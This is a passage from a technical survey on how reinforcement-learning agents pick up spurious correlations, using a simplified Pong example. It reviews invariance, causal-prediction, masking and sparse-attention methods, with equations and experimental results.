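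Absolute position can matter too. If every height in Pong is relative to the agent's paddle, the policy's input doesn't include how close the paddle is to the edge of the screen. A relative distance may also differ greatly from the distance the agent has to travel. In one of the worlds Jankovics and colleagues built, a pair of portals lets the agent jump past a wall of moving fireballs, so an object far away in a straight line may take only a short trip to reach.

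Zighem and Vie describe a similar drawback in their planning network, which gains invariance to relabelling "at the cost of geometry". The network treats two neighbouring states as unrelated until the data include a move from one to the other, so it can't use what it has learned about one state to predict what an unvisited neighbour is like.

Assuming a symmetry that fails in one place can cause errors elsewhere too. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analyses a grid world that would look the same after any quarter turn without its obstacles. The agent's state contains only its own position and the goal's. Suppose an obstacle blocks one move, while the three rotated versions of that move are free. A model that must treat all four alike can at best average them, so it predicts a one-in-four chance of being blocked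 for each. It therefore underestimates the probability of the actual outcome by 0.75 for the blocked move and by 0.25 for each free one.

These errors carry over to other states, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. If δ is a bound on the largest error in a single update, Chang and colleagues show that the error in the best action values is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

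This upper limit is ten times the single-step error when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. The actual error may be much smaller.

In their experiments, the performance of agents with strict rotational symmetry fell faster than that of the other agents as the number of obstacles grew. On a simulated robot arm with collisions and joint limits, strict symmetry made training unstable or caused it to collapse. But on a simulated swimming robot, where the symmetry is nearly exact, strictly symmetric agents were among those with the highest final returns.

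Chang and colleagues propose using the symmetry only where it holds. Their method trains one predictor constrained to follow the symmetry and another without that constraint, and switches to an unconstrained policy where the two disagree strongly. In the grid world, a simpler fix would be to add the obstacles to the entity list, so that rotating the scene would rotate them too and the symmetry would hold again.

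### The opponent's paddle is still in the list

A policy in Pong can still follow the opponent even when its encoding has the correct symmetry. The summed encoding (10, 5, 4) is the same for every order of the rows, but it still contains the opponent's height. The function ρ can use the ball's height of 10, the opponent's height of 5 or any mixture of them. If it weights the two equally, the paddle moves to 7.5 and misses the ball by 2.5.

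Removing the opponent's row changes the encoding to (10, 0, 4). The network can still process the shorter list, but a policy that follows the opponent now moves its paddle to 0.

Relative coordinates don't help either. Let a be the height of the agent's paddle, and let the policy use only b − a and e − a, the heights of the ball and the opponent relative to it. It can still choose the target height

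p = a + w₁(b − a) + w₂(e − a)

If w₁ + w₂ = 1, the a's cancel and this is the old rule p = w₁b + w₂e. If every height rises by k, the target should also rise by k, but the old rule raises it by (w₁ + w₂)k. Shift symmetry therefore requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, which training with c = 1 already imposes. The rule that follows only the ball and the rule that follows only the opponent both meet this condition, so requiring the symmetry of the old rule doesn't rule out either one.

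The shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in the real game already used a relative coordinate, the vertical distance between the two paddles. One correction they describe keeps the distance function but stops applying it to that pair.

Renaming, reordering and shifting the entities all leave the opponent level with the ball, so none of these changes can distinguish the two rules. Distinguishing them requires a change in how the opponent follows the ball, which is why other methods compare several training environments and look for relations that hold in all of them.

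## Invariance across training environments

The symmetries of the previous section are changes to the input, such as a new row order, and the designer has to name them in advance. A representation can also be invariant in a statistical sense: what it keeps has the same relation to the agent's target in every environment. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states this as an assumption about prediction in general. With c for the environment, it reads

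P_c(Y | Φ(X)) = P(Y | Φ(X)) for every c

where X is the observation, Φ the representation and Y the target. In reinforcement learning, the target can be the reward, the next state or the best action.

Neither sense of invariance implies the other. In Pong, a policy that follows the opponent can satisfy the symmetries, but only the ball has the same relation to the best paddle position for every c. Conversely, a representation that keeps only the ball's absolute height satisfies the equation above, even though its value changes when the whole scene moves.

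An algorithm can look for statistical invariance in data even if its designer does not know which entity's correlations are spurious. But most methods need data from several training environments, with each observation labeled by environment.

### Training against two opponents

Suppose half the training games have an opponent with c = 1 and half have one with c = 0.5. The rule p = w₁b + w₂e is perfect in both only if

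w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₂ = 0, and then w₁ = 1. Of the line of perfect rules, only the one that follows the ball remains. Ordinary training on all the games together will find it, so this case needs no special method.

The result changes if the agent sees the ball less clearly than the opponent. Measure heights from the middle of the screen, let b have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the agent observe b plus random noise with variance 0.25. It still observes the opponent exactly. The expected squared miss is

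(w₁ + w₂c − 1)² + 0.25w₁²

Averaged over the two opponents, this is smallest at about w₁ = 0.29 and w₂ = 0.86. The rule relies mostly on the opponent because the opponent's clean signal is more useful here than the ball's noisy one, even though only the ball's signal has a fixed scale. The best rule that uses only the ball multiplies the ball's observed height by 1/1.25 = 0.8, whatever the opponent does.

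| Rule | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | Training average | c = 0 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares (0.29, 0.86) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 2.49 |
| Ball only (0.8, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With c = 0 the opponent stands still, and with c = −1 it moves opposite to the ball. Against the opponent with c = −1, the pooled rule does worse than a paddle that never leaves the middle, which would have an error of 1. More games against the same two training opponents would not change the pooled rule, because it is already the best rule for that mixture. However, the invariant rule is less accurate than the pooled rule against any opponent with c between about 0.34 and 1.33, a range that includes both training opponents.

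The best-known method for finding the invariant rule comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It divides the predictor into a representation Φ and a final layer w. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) restates the definition: Φ supports an invariant predictor if the same w is optimal in every environment. In Pong, a representation that keeps both heights fails this test, because the best rule is e when c = 1 and 2e when c = 0.5. One that keeps only the ball's height passes, because w = 0.8 is optimal for both values of c. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski point out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that an empty representation can also pass. The method therefore chooses the representation with the lowest training error among those that pass.

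Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the training error. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes this penalty as zero only if, in each environment separately, scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would not reduce the error. The pooled Pong rule fails this check. It would do better to move the paddle 14 per cent less when c = 1 and 35 per cent more when c = 0.5. The slopes of the error with respect to this scaling are 0.37 and −0.37, so they cancel when the games are pooled. The penalty squares each slope before adding them, so they cannot cancel.

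An effect of the target can have as stable a relation to it as a cause does. Even so, a stable relation is often taken as a sign of a causal one, and *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives an example in which the invariant predictor is also the causal predictor. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the direction of causation cannot be determined from the data alone.

### Block Markov decision processes

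Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a block Markov decision process, a hidden state generates each observation, and no observation can come from two different hidden states. All environments in the family share the hidden states, their dynamics and the rewards, but differ in how the hidden state appears in the observation. In a relaxed version, the dynamics of irrelevant variables can also differ between environments.

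Zhang and colleagues add two assumptions for observations that consist of separate variables. The first is that the variables' next values are independent of one another given the current observation. The second is that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable that is not a causal ancestor of the reward. A causal ancestor is a variable that affects the reward directly or through other variables, possibly several steps later.

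Under these assumptions, they prove that the ancestors of the reward form a Markov representation, in the sense defined earlier, for every environment in the family. The representation needs more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at each step, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) therefore restates the result in terms of the causal ancestors of the return.

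The linear algorithm finds these ancestors by working backwards from the reward:

1. Take the reward as the target.
2. Use invariant causal prediction, a statistical method from 2016, to find the variables that predict the target in the same way in all training environments.
3. Take each newly found variable as a target in turn, and repeat the second step to find what predicts its next value.
4. Stop when no new variables turn up.

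In simplified Pong, the reward's causal ancestors, meaning the variables that affect it directly or indirectly, include the ball and the agent's paddle but not the opponent. If the training environments differ in suitable ways, the algorithm returns the exact set of ancestors at a chosen confidence level. But it handles only linear relations, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

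Even a correct representation does not guarantee good predictions everywhere. Suppose a learned model of the dynamics has an average error of at most δ in training. Zhang and colleagues show that its error in a new environment is at most

δ + 2LW

where L limits how fast the dynamics can change as the representation changes, and W is the distance between the distributions of represented states in the old and new environments. An agent that has learned to ignore the opponent may therefore still play badly if the new opponent sends the ball to places it rarely reached before.

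In a first test, the observation had three variables, and the third influenced nothing. Zhang and colleagues trained on three environments with different noise and then forced the third variable to new values. The algorithm had discarded that variable, so its predictions were unaffected. Ordinary least squares had given it some weight, and the error grew without limit as the forced values became more extreme.

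For non-linear problems, a neural network replaces the search over variables. An encoder produces a shared representation, from which other networks predict the reward and the next representation. A classifier is trained to identify which environment each representation came from, and the encoder is trained to make the classifier fail. Each environment also has its own encoder for the remaining information, so that a decoder can still reconstruct the full observation.

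One experiment closely resembles the noisy Pong example. The agent had to swing up and balance a pole, and it observed positions and velocities. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, and added noise only to the original. They then tested the agents with the copy multiplied by 3. Over 10 training runs, their method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than SAC trained on the pooled data or SAC with an invariant risk penalty.

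SAC also failed when the original variable had no noise, even though two noiseless environments were enough in the Pong equations. Unlike the Pong equations, this experiment included a number in the observation that identified the environment. A network can use this number to learn a separate weight on the copy for each training environment, and neither weight is right for an unseen factor.

This result assumes shared hidden dynamics, which limits how it applies to games. In the simplified Pong, the opponent only watches the ball. In the full game it also hits the ball, so its position affects later rewards, which makes it an ancestor of the reward. If the opponent moves differently in another environment, the hidden dynamics change, which the theorem does not allow. Zhang and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction would still find the right variables, but these would no longer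 form a single Markov representation for all the environments.

### A game between training environments

A weaker assumption may be enough if the target is the best action instead of the reward and the next state. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) look for a representation on which a single policy is optimal in every training environment. The dynamics can differ between environments as long as the best actions stay the same. Changing c in the simplified Pong meets this condition. A later section covers changes in dynamics that also change the best action.

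Their algorithm treats training as a game with one player per environment. Each player has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. The players take turns adjusting their own policies to raise the average policy's return in their own environments. Training has settled when it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own policy further. Under mild technical conditions, the equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant policies.

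In Pong without noise, any average on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is optimal for the c = 1 player, and any average on the line w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 is optimal for the c = 0.5 player. Only (1, 0) is optimal for both. With the noisy ball, the optimal average is (0, 1) for one player and (0, 2) for the other, so they never settle unless the representation drops the opponent. Sonar and colleagues mostly fixed the representation as the full observation and found no significant benefit from training it. None of their tests included a spurious signal that was cleaner than the relevant one.

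The first test used the linear control problem of Song and colleagues, with 20 state variables and 1,000 environment-specific inputs. The table gives the average cost in new environments, where lower is better.

| Policy | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled data | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Same, with an extra linear layer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
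| Best policy with access to the state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

The game helped at every number of environments, but even with ten it did not fully remove the dependence on the irrelevant inputs. With only 100 such inputs and five environments, the extra linear layer worked better than the game (36.3 against 42.5).

In the second test, a robot in a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It observed the type, colour and condition of nearby objects as numbers, a format close to an entity list. The training keys were red (0) or green (1), and the test keys were grey (5). Both PPO and the new method earned an average reward of 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, PPO earned 0.80 and the new method 0.85. The clearest gain was in consistency, with a standard deviation across ten training runs of 0.03 for the new method and 0.12 for PPO.

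The third test changed the dynamics. A robot learned to open doors with a hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, and was then tested on doors with a friction between 1.1 and 1.5. At 1.5, the success rate was 78.2 per cent for PPO and 81.0 per cent for the new method, a small difference compared with the variation of about 13 points between runs. The methods differed more in the technique they learned. The new method used the robot's hook properly in all five runs, while in three of five PPO used the outside of the hook, which works at low friction but is less reliable at higher friction.

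### How much the environments must differ

All these methods can reject a spurious feature only if its relation to the target varies in training. *Feature Matching Intervention* notes that with a single environment, being optimal in all environments means being optimal in that one, and the method reduces to ordinary training. Many environments don't help if the feature is the same in all of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a variable that is constant throughout training. A representation that includes this variable passes every check in training but fails when the variable changes in a test environment.

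The usual solution is to create the variation deliberately. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, builds training sets that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. A simulator's designer can do the same by programming several opponents, but needs some idea of what to vary.

Varying every feature may still not be enough. Suppose the other side in Pong has two paddles. In one environment, the first paddle follows the ball and the second stays in the middle of the screen. In the other, they swap roles. Each paddle's relation to the ball changes completely, yet the sum of their heights equals the ball's height in both environments. A rule that adds the two heights never misses in training and outperforms one that uses the noisy ball position, but it fails in a third environment where both paddles stay in the middle. *Is Spurious Correlation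 Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes the general point that individual features can vary a great deal while some combination of them hardly varies.

This example has two spurious features and two environments, but it needs three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a linear classification problem, invariant risk minimisation recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than environment-specific features. Otherwise, the predictor it finds relies on some of those features, and a predictor that uses only such features can have a lower training error than the right one. An entity list with 20 spurious numbers could therefore require 21 environments.

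*Invariant Risk Minimization* calls its theoretical requirement pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in experiments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows more slowly than the number of spurious features, although the proof assumes a rather special linear model. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs only two environments for classification. For regression, which includes choosing a paddle height, its guarantee still requires one more environment than there are spurious features.

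The symmetries of the previous section can also reduce the number of inputs that could be spurious. If a linear policy sums the rows of five vehicles before applying its weights, it weights only five sums, one per attribute, instead of 25 separate numbers, so at most five of its inputs can be spurious.

Less is known about non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost identical to the invariant one in training and nearly optimal under the penalised objective. On sufficiently different test data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and if the spurious correlations are reversed, it is almost always wrong. This proves that the objective does not rule out such predictors, but not that training will find them. *Context-Adaptive Inference*, published in July 2026, still lists failures in both linear and non-linear settings as weaknesses of the method.

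Another response is to drop the assumption that any relation is fully stable. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) allows the relation between inputs and target to vary with the environment, and assumes only that the environments share an underlying structure. This covers more situations, but new environments must still share that structure with the training environments.

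### Each policy as an environment

An agent can generate some variation without new opponents or simulators, because each policy leads it to different states. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats every policy that collects data as a separate environment. A correlation that exists only because of one policy's behavior, as in the Frozen T-Maze, should disappear under another policy.

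Their target is the next value of each state variable, and each variable gets its own representation. Writing xⁱ for the next value of variable i, the representation φᵢ is model-invariant if it groups two states s₁ and s₂ together exactly when

P(xⁱ | s₁, a) = P(xⁱ | s₂, a)

for every action a and every possible next value. Tomar and colleagues prove that keeping only the direct causes of variable i satisfies this definition, provided the variables' next values don't depend on one another.

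The separate representations let an agent make predictions for combinations of values it has never seen. In one example, each of three variables takes a whole-number value from −10 to 10 and depends only on its own previous value. A learner that treats each combination as a separate state needs data on all 21³ = 9,261 combinations, while one that uses this causal structure needs data on only 3 × 21 = 63 values. If the representations are only approximately right, the errors for the individual variables add up, so the representations need to be more accurate when there are more variables.

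This kind of invariance improves the agent's model of the world, but it doesn't make the policy ignore the opponent. In Pong, the model would learn to predict the opponent's paddle from the ball, and that prediction would fail for a new value of c. The theory excludes this case because it requires the rule for the predicted variable to be the same in every environment.

For non-linear problems, the practical algorithm drops the environment labels. It trains two models from different random starting weights on different samples, and penalises differences in their patterns of predictions for one randomly chosen variable at a time. The idea is that the two models will learn different accidental correlations. But they may well share a correlation present in all the data, such as the one between ball and opponent.

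On a simulated humanoid robot, the penalised model predicted better than an ordinary one when data were scarce (around 200,000 to 500,000 samples), but the difference disappeared with more data. Tomar and colleagues also used the models to train policies, with mixed results. With predictions five steps ahead, the return rose from 4,305 to 6,602 for a running robot called Cheetah but fell from 2,440 to 2,162 for a four-legged robot. These tests measured learning speed in the training environment, not performance in a changed one.

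### Separating correlated features

Two other methods were designed from the start to work without labelled environments. The first is meant to keep correlated features separate in the representation. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from images, where a single number in the representation can encode both an object's colour and its shape. A change of colour then disturbs the shape information that the policy uses.

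Earlier methods separated features by making them statistically independent, which is impossible if they are correlated in the data. Dunion and colleagues require only conditional independence. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) measures how much Y reveals about X once Z is known, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Their method minimises

I(zₙ ; z₋ₙ | previous zₙ, previous action)

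for each feature zₙ, where z₋ₙ stands for all the other features. The theory calls for the whole history of the feature and the actions, because past states and actions are what link the features. In practice the method uses only the latest step, since longer histories slowed learning.

To estimate this quantity, the algorithm finds moments with a similar previous feature value and action, and swaps the other features between them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real combinations from swapped ones. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, which is possible only if the other features contain no further information about zₙ.

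The experiments used four simulated control tasks. Each task had two versions of a robot or other mechanism, with different dimensions and therefore different best policies. In training, one version was blue 95 per cent of the time and the other was green 95 per cent of the time. When the experimenters reversed or removed this correlation, agents trained with the added objective had zero-shot returns that were on average 77 per cent higher across the tasks than those of agents trained with the same algorithm without it, but training took 67 per cent longer.

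An entity list already provides much of this separation because it stores the ball and the opponent in separate entries, but the policy can still learn to follow either one. In these experiments, training favoured shape over colour because 5 per cent of episodes had the unusual colour. If the ball and the opponent are always level during training, there are no such exceptions, and separating the features does not determine which one the policy follows.

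### Making the missing combinations

The second method creates exceptions artificially. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Neither causes the other, but hidden factors called confounders, such as human activity, influence what the car sees. A car trained under these conditions may drive badly when a special event fills the roads at night.

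Ding and colleagues add hidden confounders to the dynamics in their formal model and seek the policy with the best return under the worst plausible distribution of those confounders. Earlier robust methods instead allow for small, unstructured changes in the dynamics. For rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of T steps, Ding and colleagues prove that on some problems their policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 higher than the earlier approach's, however large a change the earlier approach allows for.

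The agent cannot observe the confounder, so the algorithm approximates the effect of changing it. It picks one entry i of a recorded state s and replaces it with the same entry from another recorded state k. It chooses the state k that maximises

(sⁱ − kⁱ)² / (squared distance between s and k in all other entries)

The replacement therefore comes from a state that differs greatly in this entry but is otherwise similar. A learned model then predicts the reward and next state for the altered state. A penalty encourages this model to use few inputs. The SAC-based agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

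Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight driving and robot-arm tasks with low-dimensional states. In four tasks, the spurious correlation involved an irrelevant feature, such as brightness. In the other four, it connected two relevant features, such as the positions of a door and its handle. The table gives rewards as a fraction of SAC's reward in the original environment.

| Task | Correlated features | SAC, shifted test | New method, shifted test | New method, original |
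|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | one irrelevant | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | one irrelevant | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | one irrelevant | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | one irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | both relevant | 0.13 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | both relevant | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Stack | both relevant | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Door | both relevant | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

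The new method lost little performance in the original environments and did better than SAC in every shifted one. Methods that trained with small random disturbances sometimes did worse than SAC after the shift. Penalising SAC for using many inputs helped when one feature was irrelevant, but not when both were relevant, because the policy then needs both features and has to handle new combinations of them.

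Results were good when 20 to 70 per cent of the data was altered, but altering 1 per cent gave no protection and altering more than 80 per cent harmed performance everywhere. Ding and colleagues also warn that a swap can lower performance by breaking a genuine causal link between two entries.

In Pong with c = 1, swapping entries can produce an observation that never occurs in training, such as a ball at 10 with the opponent at 0. But the learned model has to supply the reward for that observation, and it was trained only on games in which the two heights were equal. A model that bases the reward on the opponent fits those games as well as one that uses the ball, and it needs just as few inputs. Swapping therefore shifts the ambiguity between ball and opponent from the policy to the model, and resolving it still requires some real games in which the two are at different heights.

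## Compact representations, and whether the removal of information generalises

Most of the methods in the previous section need data from several training environments. A simpler proposal is to give the policy as little information as possible. The argument for it has three premises:

- A policy with fewer inputs has fewer shortcuts available.
- The policy doesn't need the inputs it loses.
- The function that decides what to discard also works in states the agent never encountered in training.

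Each premise can fail while the other two hold. In the Frozen T-Maze, for example, the agent's habits made a needed variable look useless.

### Fewer inputs and fewer shortcuts

Deleting the opponent from the list fixed the agents in Pong because a policy can't follow an opponent it doesn't observe. But a person chose which entry to delete, and a method that only minimises the number of inputs wouldn't necessarily remove the same one. If the policy in simplified Pong can keep only one number, the opponent's height gives as much training reward as the ball's height and takes up the same amount of space.

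Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, analyse this problem for the information bottleneck, a standard method of compression. They study robots that learn from demonstrations, and split the state s into a relevant part μ and an irrelevant part η. The representation is z and the expert's action is a. The bottleneck minimises

λI(s; z) − I(z; a)

where I(x; y) measures how much x and y reveal about each other, and λ sets the strength of the compression. The first term splits into two:

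I(s; z) = I(η; z | μ) + I(μ; z)

Only I(η; z | μ) measures irrelevant information. The other term penalises keeping information that the policy needs. If λ is too small, the representation can keep irrelevant inputs that predict the action in training, and if λ is too large, it can lose relevant ones. In Pong with c = 1, even a penalty on I(η; z | μ) alone would not help. The opponent's height adds no information once the ball's height is known, so this term is zero for a representation that contains only the opponent's height.

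TransMASK replaces the compression term with a matrix of weights M, and the policy acts on z = Ms. The weights in each row are positive and sum to one, so increasing the weight on one input reduces the total weight on the others. Training minimises only the error in predicting the expert's action. In an example by Parekh and colleagues, one input is a noisy copy of another, and the noise should lead training to shift weight towards the original.

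With two inputs, a row of the table computes w₁b + w₂e with w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is part of the line of perfect rules in Pong. The inputs compete for weight, and the ball gets more if the opponent lags behind it, but the opponent can get more if the ball sometimes flickers out of view, as the earlier calculation showed. The competition therefore selects the input that is more reliable in training, which may not be the relevant one.

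In some of the tests, simulated robot arms had to move a green block lying among four others, and the lighting, tables and block colours changed after training. Parekh and colleagues report more successes in changed scenes than with other representation methods, but they give the margin as at least 30 per cent in one place and about 9 per cent in another.

In Atari, the shortcuts that disappeared depended on what was removed from the input. Blüml and colleagues found that agents trained on images without backgrounds coped much better with visual changes, but remained vulnerable to changes in gameplay, such as different traffic in Freeway. With the background blacked out, the policy can still use every relation between the moving objects. The smallest input, the list of object attributes, also gave the worst result against the still opponent in Pong.

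### Whether the policy needs what it loses

Whether an input is needed depends on what the representation has to preserve. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki et al., 2026) summarises three standards from earlier theory. The strictest requires the representation to preserve rewards and dynamics, a weaker one the expected return of each action, and the weakest only the action that a policy chooses. A weaker standard allows the representation to merge more states, including states that would require different actions if the environment changed.

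Ordinary training algorithms differ in which states they represent similarly. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained the same network with DQN and with PPO to reach a goal in a maze. Both agents solved it. The DQN network gave similar internal codes to states that were equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, whereas the PPO network gave similar codes to states with the same best action. These groupings are very different, since only 5 per cent of the pairs of states that shared a best action were equivalent under the symmetry.

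DQN learns the value of actions and reuses old data, so either property could explain why its grouping differs from PPO's. An algorithm that learns values but, like PPO, uses only fresh data produced the same grouping as DQN, which suggests that the learning objective explains the difference. When the experimenters moved agents from one Atari game to another, earlier training helped DQN more than PPO, which mostly gained nothing or did worse. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between grouping and transfer as a correlation because they didn't change the grouping while keeping the algorithm fixed.

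Training reward can also fail to show which inputs an agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river and must avoid the banks. Blüml and colleagues removed the river from the image along with the rest of the background. In the original game, agents with the four kinds of masked input scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly above the 7,849 of agents that observed the full image. In an altered version called Linear River, however, the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agents with the full image scored 6,689. The visible objects may reveal enough about the river's course in the original game but not in the altered one.

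### When the filter itself fails

Many methods learn a filter together with the policy. A common design computes a mask M(s), with a number between 0 and 1 for each input, and multiplies the inputs by it:

π(M(s) ⊙ s)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Horsch and colleagues point out that M is usually an ordinary neural network that takes the whole state as input. It has learned what to remove only in the training states, and nothing guarantees that it will make the same choice elsewhere.

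Suppose a mask in Pong has learned to keep the ball and remove the opponent, M(b, e) = (1, 0), whenever the two are level. The policy then ignores the opponent throughout training. But when the ball is at 10 and the opponent at 0, the mask network receives a combination that was absent from training, and it may produce (0, 1), which removes the ball and keeps the opponent. The spurious feature can therefore still affect the policy indirectly, by changing the mask.

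TransMASK avoids this failure because its table of weights is the same in every state. Parekh and colleagues argue that a mask that depends on the state gives irrelevant information another path into the policy. But a fixed mask has to keep every input that is ever relevant. Horsch and colleagues note that the relevant inputs often change during an episode, as in the earlier traffic-light example.

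### Sparse masked attention

Horsch and colleagues let the mask depend on the state but restrict how much of the state can affect each part of it. Their network works in five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a set of tokens, each describing one region and its position. (With an entity list, each row could be a token.)
2. For every pair of tokens i and j, the network computes a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ that serve only for masking. The probability of keeping the connection is σ(qᵢ·kⱼ + β), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β adjusts how many connections are open at the start of training.
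3. The network draws a 0 or a 1 with this probability. A 0 deletes the attention weight between the two tokens, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one.
4. Later layers repeat this with the updated tokens, and a last layer combines the tokens into one output for the policy.
5. The training procedure counts the active paths, meaning the unbroken routes from an input token to the output, and penalises the network if the count is too far from a target.

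The penalty is the average of

(α − active paths / maximum possible paths)²

where α is the permitted fraction of paths. With α = 1 the network should use every connection, and with α = 0 it should use no input at all. The main experiments used α = 0.05.

The count has to cover all the layers because information can travel indirectly. If the output does not attend to the opponent's token but attends to the ball's token, and the ball's token attended to the opponent's one layer earlier, the opponent still influences the output.

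An example network has two tokens, ball and opponent, and two attention layers before the output. In each layer, a token can receive information from itself through attention, from the other token through attention, and from itself through a bypass around the layer. With all these connections open, there are 18 paths to the output. If the output and both layers attend only to the ball, 4 paths (22 per cent) remain, and the penalty is about 0.03 with α = 0.05. A network that attends only to the opponent also has 4 paths and the same penalty, so the penalty does not determine which token the network keeps.

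The design improves the reliability of the filter instead. In the first layer, each connection depends only on its two tokens, so an unfamiliar background in one corner can't change the connection between two tokens elsewhere. In later layers, a token may contain information from many others, but only from a few if few paths are open. This protection is partial, because the mask can still wrongly open or close a connection when one of its two tokens is unfamiliar.

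### Dodgeball and maze

Horsch and colleagues tested the method on ten Procgen games. For each game they trained agents with PPO on the usual 200 levels, tested them on 100 others, and repeated this with 10 random seeds. They compared four networks: a standard convolutional network, an attention network, the same attention network with a learned mask over the pixels, and the sparse version. The table gives the average return on the training levels, then on new levels, for five of the games.

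| Game | Convolutional | Attention | Attention with pixel mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 → 2.19 | 5.33 → 3.85 | 6.81 → 4.86 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Maze | 9.26 → 4.69 | 5.78 → 4.88 | 6.34 → 4.49 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| Bigfish | 9.73 → 2.35 | 14.42 → 11.32 | 15.75 → 11.96 | 26.51 → 21.61 |
| Chaser | 7.80 → 6.12 | 3.19 → 2.71 | 2.26 → 2.25 | 9.33 → 8.73 |
| Coinrun | 9.78 → 8.92 | 9.68 → 8.42 | 9.32 → 8.21 | 9.51 → 8.84 |

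Sparse attention had a higher average return on new levels than ordinary attention in all ten games, though the difference was small in some, such as Coinrun. The pixel mask raised the return in four games and lowered it in six, mostly by small amounts. Horsch and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the difficulty of learning a mask that works in unseen states.

They chose Dodgeball and Maze as opposites. In Dodgeball, the agent has to avoid walls, enemies and thrown balls, so its next move depends mainly on its immediate surroundings. In Maze, the correct turn can depend on almost the whole layout, so there is little information that can be removed. Sparsity nearly tripled the return on new levels in Dodgeball and raised it by about a tenth in Maze.

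Much of sparse attention's improvement in Dodgeball came from learning the game better, since it scored 7.9 points more than ordinary attention on the training levels and 7.1 more on new ones. The agents also kept more of their training return on new levels, 83 per cent compared with 72. In Maze they kept less. Their training return rose from 5.78 to 9.77, close to the convolutional network's 9.26, but most of that gain disappeared on new levels.

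Maps of the agents' attention give the most direct evidence that a filter failed. In a Dodgeball training level, the agent with the pixel mask concentrated on the area around itself. In a new level, it also used places with no apparent connection to the task. The sparse agent concentrated on its surroundings in both levels. These are individual examples, and the earlier caution about importance maps applies to them too.

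When Horsch and colleagues varied α, every level of sparsity they tried helped in Dodgeball, and a wide range of values worked in the other games. They know of no efficient way to find the best value. They assume that the relevant features occupy separate parts of the observation, and this is truer of a clean entity list than of an image. Like other Procgen results, theirs cover new layouts and appearances but not changed dynamics.

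### Causal attention over object slots

A softer approach is to reduce an entity's influence without removing it. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent that learns to divide an image into five slots, each intended to hold one object, plus a fixed background. A world model predicts how the slots will change and what reward will follow, and the policy trains on these predictions.

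For each slot k, a small network estimates a score pₖ between 0 and 1, the probability that the object matters for the decision. The policy has an extra token that produces the action. The attention that this token pays to slot k is multiplied by pₖ, and the attention of slot i to slot k is multiplied by

pᵢpₖ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pₖ)

The results are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the ball has a score of 0.9 and the opponent 0.1, and the action token would otherwise attend to both equally. The ball then gets 90 per cent of the attention to the two slots. The factor for attention between ball and opponent is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which also weakens the indirect route from the opponent through the ball's slot.

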